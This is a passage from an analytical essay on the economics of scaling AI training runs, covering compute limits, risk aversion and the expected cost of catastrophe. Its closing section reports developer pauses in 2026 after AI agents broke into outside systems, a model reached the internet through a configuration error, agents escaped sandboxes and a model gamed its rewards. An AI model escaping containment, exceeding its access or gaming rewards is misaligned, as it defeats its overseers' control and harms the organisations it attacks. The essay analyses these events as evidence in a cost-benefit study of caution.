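| 10^31 FLOP | A three-month run becomes infeasible | 4.3 |

Two or three more tenfold steps in training compute look physically possible this decade, and perhaps four eventually with something like today's technology. These are steps in raw compute, and better algorithms add to them. The electricity limit is also less strict than it looks. Epoch AI calculated that power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, and a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power.

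Larger expansions take longer to build. A developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion's worth takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes two to three years, and a $300 billion expansion needs new chip factories, which take four to five. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect might be half as large, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

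Investors also prefer to grow in tenfold increments and check the returns before going on, and long lead times slow each check. A developer who orders a system ten times larger today may wait two or three years for it to open. By then, ordinary progress will have let the developer try that tenfold step on its old budget. The larger system will still be one step ahead, but the developer will have paid for it before learning whether the earlier step was enough.

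### From a chance per step to a chance per year

A constant chance per tenfold step gives a constant chance per year only while compute grows at a steady rate. At 14-fold growth every two years, a developer takes about 0.57 of a tenfold step each year. If budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar improves. That improvement is projected at 2.2-fold every two years, or 0.17 of a step a year, which is about a third as fast. The slowdown is projected to come between 2027 and 2029, unless AI earns enough by then to pay for systems costing hundreds of billions of dollars or developers pool their money.

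Suppose each tenfold step in effective compute has a 10% chance of success. The yearly chance then depends on what happens to algorithms, here improving threefold a year at first:

| Assumption about algorithms | Chance per year while spending grows | Chance per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They don't improve | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| They keep improving threefold a year | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| They slow down as much as compute does | 10.5% | 3.2% |

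Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to expect the case in the last row, because much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from growing compute. Over ten years, a 10.5% yearly chance gives a 67% chance overall, and a 3.2% yearly chance gives 28%. A forecaster who believes that every step is equally promising should therefore still expect transformative AI either fairly soon, before budgets stop growing, or much later.

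A slowdown weakens the spender's case for waiting. In the last row, a tenfold step at constant spending takes 3.2 years instead of 1.7, so buying it early is worth about $270 billion instead of $150 billion, which is still far less than the $1 trillion cost of the run.

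## Where a spender should stop when ruin or catastrophe is possible

The stopping rule so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same however few the spender has left, and that every success is good. A spender who follows it would pay up to $1 trillion for a 10% chance of $10 trillion, even if failure would leave them with almost nothing, and would ignore the possibility that a transformative model does harm. The stopping point is lower if each dollar matters more as the spender's money runs out, and the possibility of harm can mean that no run is worth buying.

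### The most a cautious spender should pay

Take a company worth $1.4 trillion that could buy that 10% chance. If it pays $1 trillion, nine times out of ten it ends up with $400 billion. Economists describe reluctance to gamble like this with a utility function, a formula for how much somebody values each level of wealth. Under logarithmic utility, equal proportional changes count equally, so the pleasure of doubling one's wealth exactly offsets the pain of halving it. The most the company should pay is the price C at which gambling is no better than keeping the money. In trillions of dollars:

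0.9 × ln(1.4 − C) + 0.1 × ln(11.4 − C) = ln 1.4

The solution is about $290 billion, less than a third of the gamble's average value of $1 trillion. Paying the full $1 trillion would be as bad for this company as losing 60% of its wealth for certain.

A bigger prize hardly raises the limit. With a $100 trillion prize it rises to $530 billion, whereas a risk-neutral spender's limit would rise tenfold. Economists measure this caution by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral spender and 1 for logarithmic utility. At a γ of 2 the company should pay at most $124 billion, and no prize could push the limit past $140 billion, a tenth of its wealth. A cautious spender's stopping point depends more on wealth than on the size of the prize, which was the most important factor for a risk-neutral spender.

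In the worked example, the company with logarithmic utility buys the $10 billion and $100 billion runs because it would pay up to $288 billion for the first and $318 billion for the second. It would pay at most $340 billion for the third run, which costs $1 trillion, so it stops after the second. It would need to be worth about $17 trillion to accept the third run on its own.

Sharing the run among investors changes this. After two failures the company has $1.29 trillion, and its best stake in the third run is about $36 billion, in return for 3.6% of the prize. Twenty-eight investors with the same wealth would willingly pay for the whole run between them. So a developer can nearly ignore risk on its shareholders' behalf if their shares are a small part of their savings. If it borrows, it may take too much risk, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares and lenders bear the rest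 of the loss. But a bankrupt developer loses its staff, its customers and its chance to buy later runs, and its shareholders may not recover the value of those elsewhere.

### Overbuilding by a year

Dario Amodei described this danger in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic began the year with annual revenue of about $10 billion, which had been growing tenfold a year. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order them in advance based on that forecast, at a cost of about $5 trillion over five years. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, Anthropic would have $250 billion of revenue against a $1 trillion annual bill.

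He was much surer about the technology than about sales. He had a hunch that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, but thought that trillions in revenue might take one to five years to follow. He therefore accepted the smaller risks of turning customers away if demand was very strong and of some financial strain if it was weak.

Patel argued instead that buying too little is the greater danger. Because all the world's wages were at stake, he said, anyone who truly expected a country of geniuses should want as much compute as possible. If customers were slow to use the geniuses, they could start their own companies or do AI research. He thought Amodei's caution better suited someone who expected to wait ten years for them. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion, Patel answered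 that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

The arithmetic supports Amodei unless such a competitor exists. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is about half a tenfold step. With a 10% chance per step and a $10 trillion prize, the extra $700 billion would add about $520 billion of expected value even if all of it went into training, so a risk-neutral spender should refuse too. Sales since then also support him. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was ahead of the tenfold trend, but its growth from the second quarter to the third was less than fivefold at an annual rate. A company that had committed to $1 trillion a year would now be heading for the outcome he described.

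### When success can be a disaster

A run that succeeds might also cause a catastrophe, for instance if people lose control of the model or somebody uses it to build a weapon. If success leads to disaster with probability q, and the disaster costs L, the prize V becomes

(1 − q) × V − q × L

With V at $10 trillion and L at $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output, each percentage point of q reduces the prize by $1.1 trillion, so the prize reaches zero when q is about 9%. Above that, a larger chance of success makes a run worse, and a spender who counts the whole loss should not buy one at any price.

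| Chance that success is a disaster | Value of success | Largest run worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2% | $7.8 trillion | $100 billion |
| 5% | $4.5 trillion | $100 billion |
| 8.5% | $650 billion | $10 billion |
| 9.1% or more | zero or less | none |

The $1 trillion run stops being worthwhile at a risk of 1.8%, because it barely paid for itself even without the risk. The cheap runs remain worthwhile almost up to the threshold. A spender who is unsure whether q is 5% or 15% therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a smaller run, because the uncertainty is about whether to attempt transformative AI at all.

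Estimates of the risk lie on both sides of the 9% threshold. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The loss in the example may also be far too small. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which makes the lives of all Americans worth about $3,400 trillion. With a loss of that size and the same prize, the threshold falls to 0.3%. But the threshold depends on the ratio of the loss to the prize, and the public's prize would also be larger because customers gain from AI too.

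The formula also leaves out disasters during training. A run that falls short of transformative AI could still produce a model that escapes or attacks something important. If each run carried a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster, whether or not it succeeded, the expected loss would be $1 trillion, enough to cancel the value of a 10% chance at the prize.

### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep going until the expected loss of life outweighs another year's growth, which happens when

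value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth some $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive.

The speed of that rise depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated chance of extinction to one in three. With a γ of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With a γ of 3, it stops after 2.4 years at a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society shouldn't start at all, whatever γ is. Jones wrote that his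 risk figures were "completely made up".

His second model avoids them by solving for the largest one-time risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or brings a singularity, which here means immediate unlimited consumption. It may also halve the death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
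|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more, because consumption can then improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives have no such limit, and they come from a lower chance of dying, which can be compared directly with the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

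In the terms of the worked example, a cutoff of 35% means that the loss is about twice the prize, and a cutoff of 4.9% means that it is about 19 times the prize. The example's ratio of ten lies between them. Anyone who objects to the 9% threshold has to dispute this ratio, and Jones's results suggest that it depends more on views about risk and medicine than on views about economic growth.

A company with logarithmic utility never stakes everything, because its formula puts an infinite penalty on losing all its money. The same utility makes a whole society reckless in Jones's model, where death has only a finite penalty and people will risk it for enough extra consumption.

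Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Putting more weight on future generations can move the cutoff in either direction. At a γ of 2, it lowers the cutoff for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does, because future people would also live longer.

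The risk also depends on what people spend to reduce it. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed a 1% extinction risk over ten years and that spending could remove half of it. He found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across many sets of assumptions, the recommended share averaged above 8%, more than three times the share of GDP that the largest builders of data centres are investing in 2026. In the worked example, lowering q by one percentage point adds $110 billion to the value of a run with a 10% chance of success, as much as the first two runs cost together.

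How much spending on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe is unclear. Gan modelled a laboratory that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, giving up about two months of customer services. Compared with going at full speed, this cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one scenario and from 75% to 51% in another. Both results are above the 9% threshold. Gan presents these as scenarios built on judgements about risk, not as estimates.

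### Why a developer ignores most of the loss

A company can't lose more than it has. If a disaster costs the world $100 trillion and the developer is worth $1.4 trillion, the other $98.6 trillion falls on people who had no say in the decision. A risk-neutral developer that counts only its own loss would buy the $1 trillion run at up to a 17% chance of disaster, and would buy some run until the chance reaches nearly 88%.

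Owners and staff would die in an extinction like everyone else, and many of them care about other people, so real developers presumably count more of the loss than this. But if a rival will make the same attempt anyway, a developer that holds back gives up its share of the prize and hardly reduces the world's risk. If every developer reasons this way, they all go ahead.

A developer also ignores benefits that go to others. If its $10 trillion gain is only a tenth of the public's, the public's threshold with a $100 trillion loss is 50% instead of 9%. So a private decision can be too cautious as well as too bold. The neglected benefits grow with the number of customers, but an extinction would kill everyone, and at anything like the official value of a life, that neglected loss is much larger than the neglected benefits.

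### Runs that developers halted in 2026

Developers held back some runs in 2026 because of danger, not poor returns. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while smaller runs tested its safeguards. It described "great cost and delays" to its research and reported that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

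A second halt followed within a month, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet in September and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have agents attack its own defences. Some of them escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, through previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

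Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three halts involving its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

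On 30 November Anthropic went further and postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Smaller research runs continue, and the company may extend the pre-training delay if its security hasn't improved enough, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

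All of these were delays, and none set a maximum size for a run. In the essay announcing the last delay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A short delay is cheap in the worked example. Postponing a 10% chance at the $10 trillion prize by six weeks costs about $11 billion at a 10% discount rate. Someone who counts the full $100 trillion loss should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer that counts only its own $1.4 trillion needs a reduction of a whole percentage point.

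Each percentage point that a pause adds to a competitor's chance of winning the prize costs the developer another $10 billion but costs the world little. OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt it competitively and asked for common standards, so that companies that take more time don't fall behind. One would expect this if the halts were worthwhile for the public but only marginally so for the company.

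Longer delays can also be worthwhile. With a 5% chance of disaster, success is worth $4.5 trillion. If waiting 1.7 years lowered that chance to about 4.2%, the delay would be justified even if the run cost nothing.

### The stopping points side by side

Every case in the table uses the same $10 trillion prize, rising chances and four run sizes. The spender who can wait gets the next step 1.7 years later at a tenth of the price. The risk-averse company has logarithmic utility and starts with $1.4 trillion. A catastrophe costs $100 trillion. Each limit is the highest price at which that run is worth buying today.

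| Spender | Limit for the $100 billion run | Limit for the $1 trillion run | Largest run bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $1.11 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Able to wait | $186 billion | $209 billion | $100 billion |
| Risk-averse | $318 billion | $340 billion | $100 billion |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | $500 billion | $563 billion | $100 billion |
| 5% chance of catastrophe, counting only its own $1.4 trillion loss | $1.05 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $1 trillion |
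| 5% chance of catastrophe and able to wait | $84 billion | $94 billion | $10 billion |
| More than 9.1% chance of catastrophe | none | none | none |
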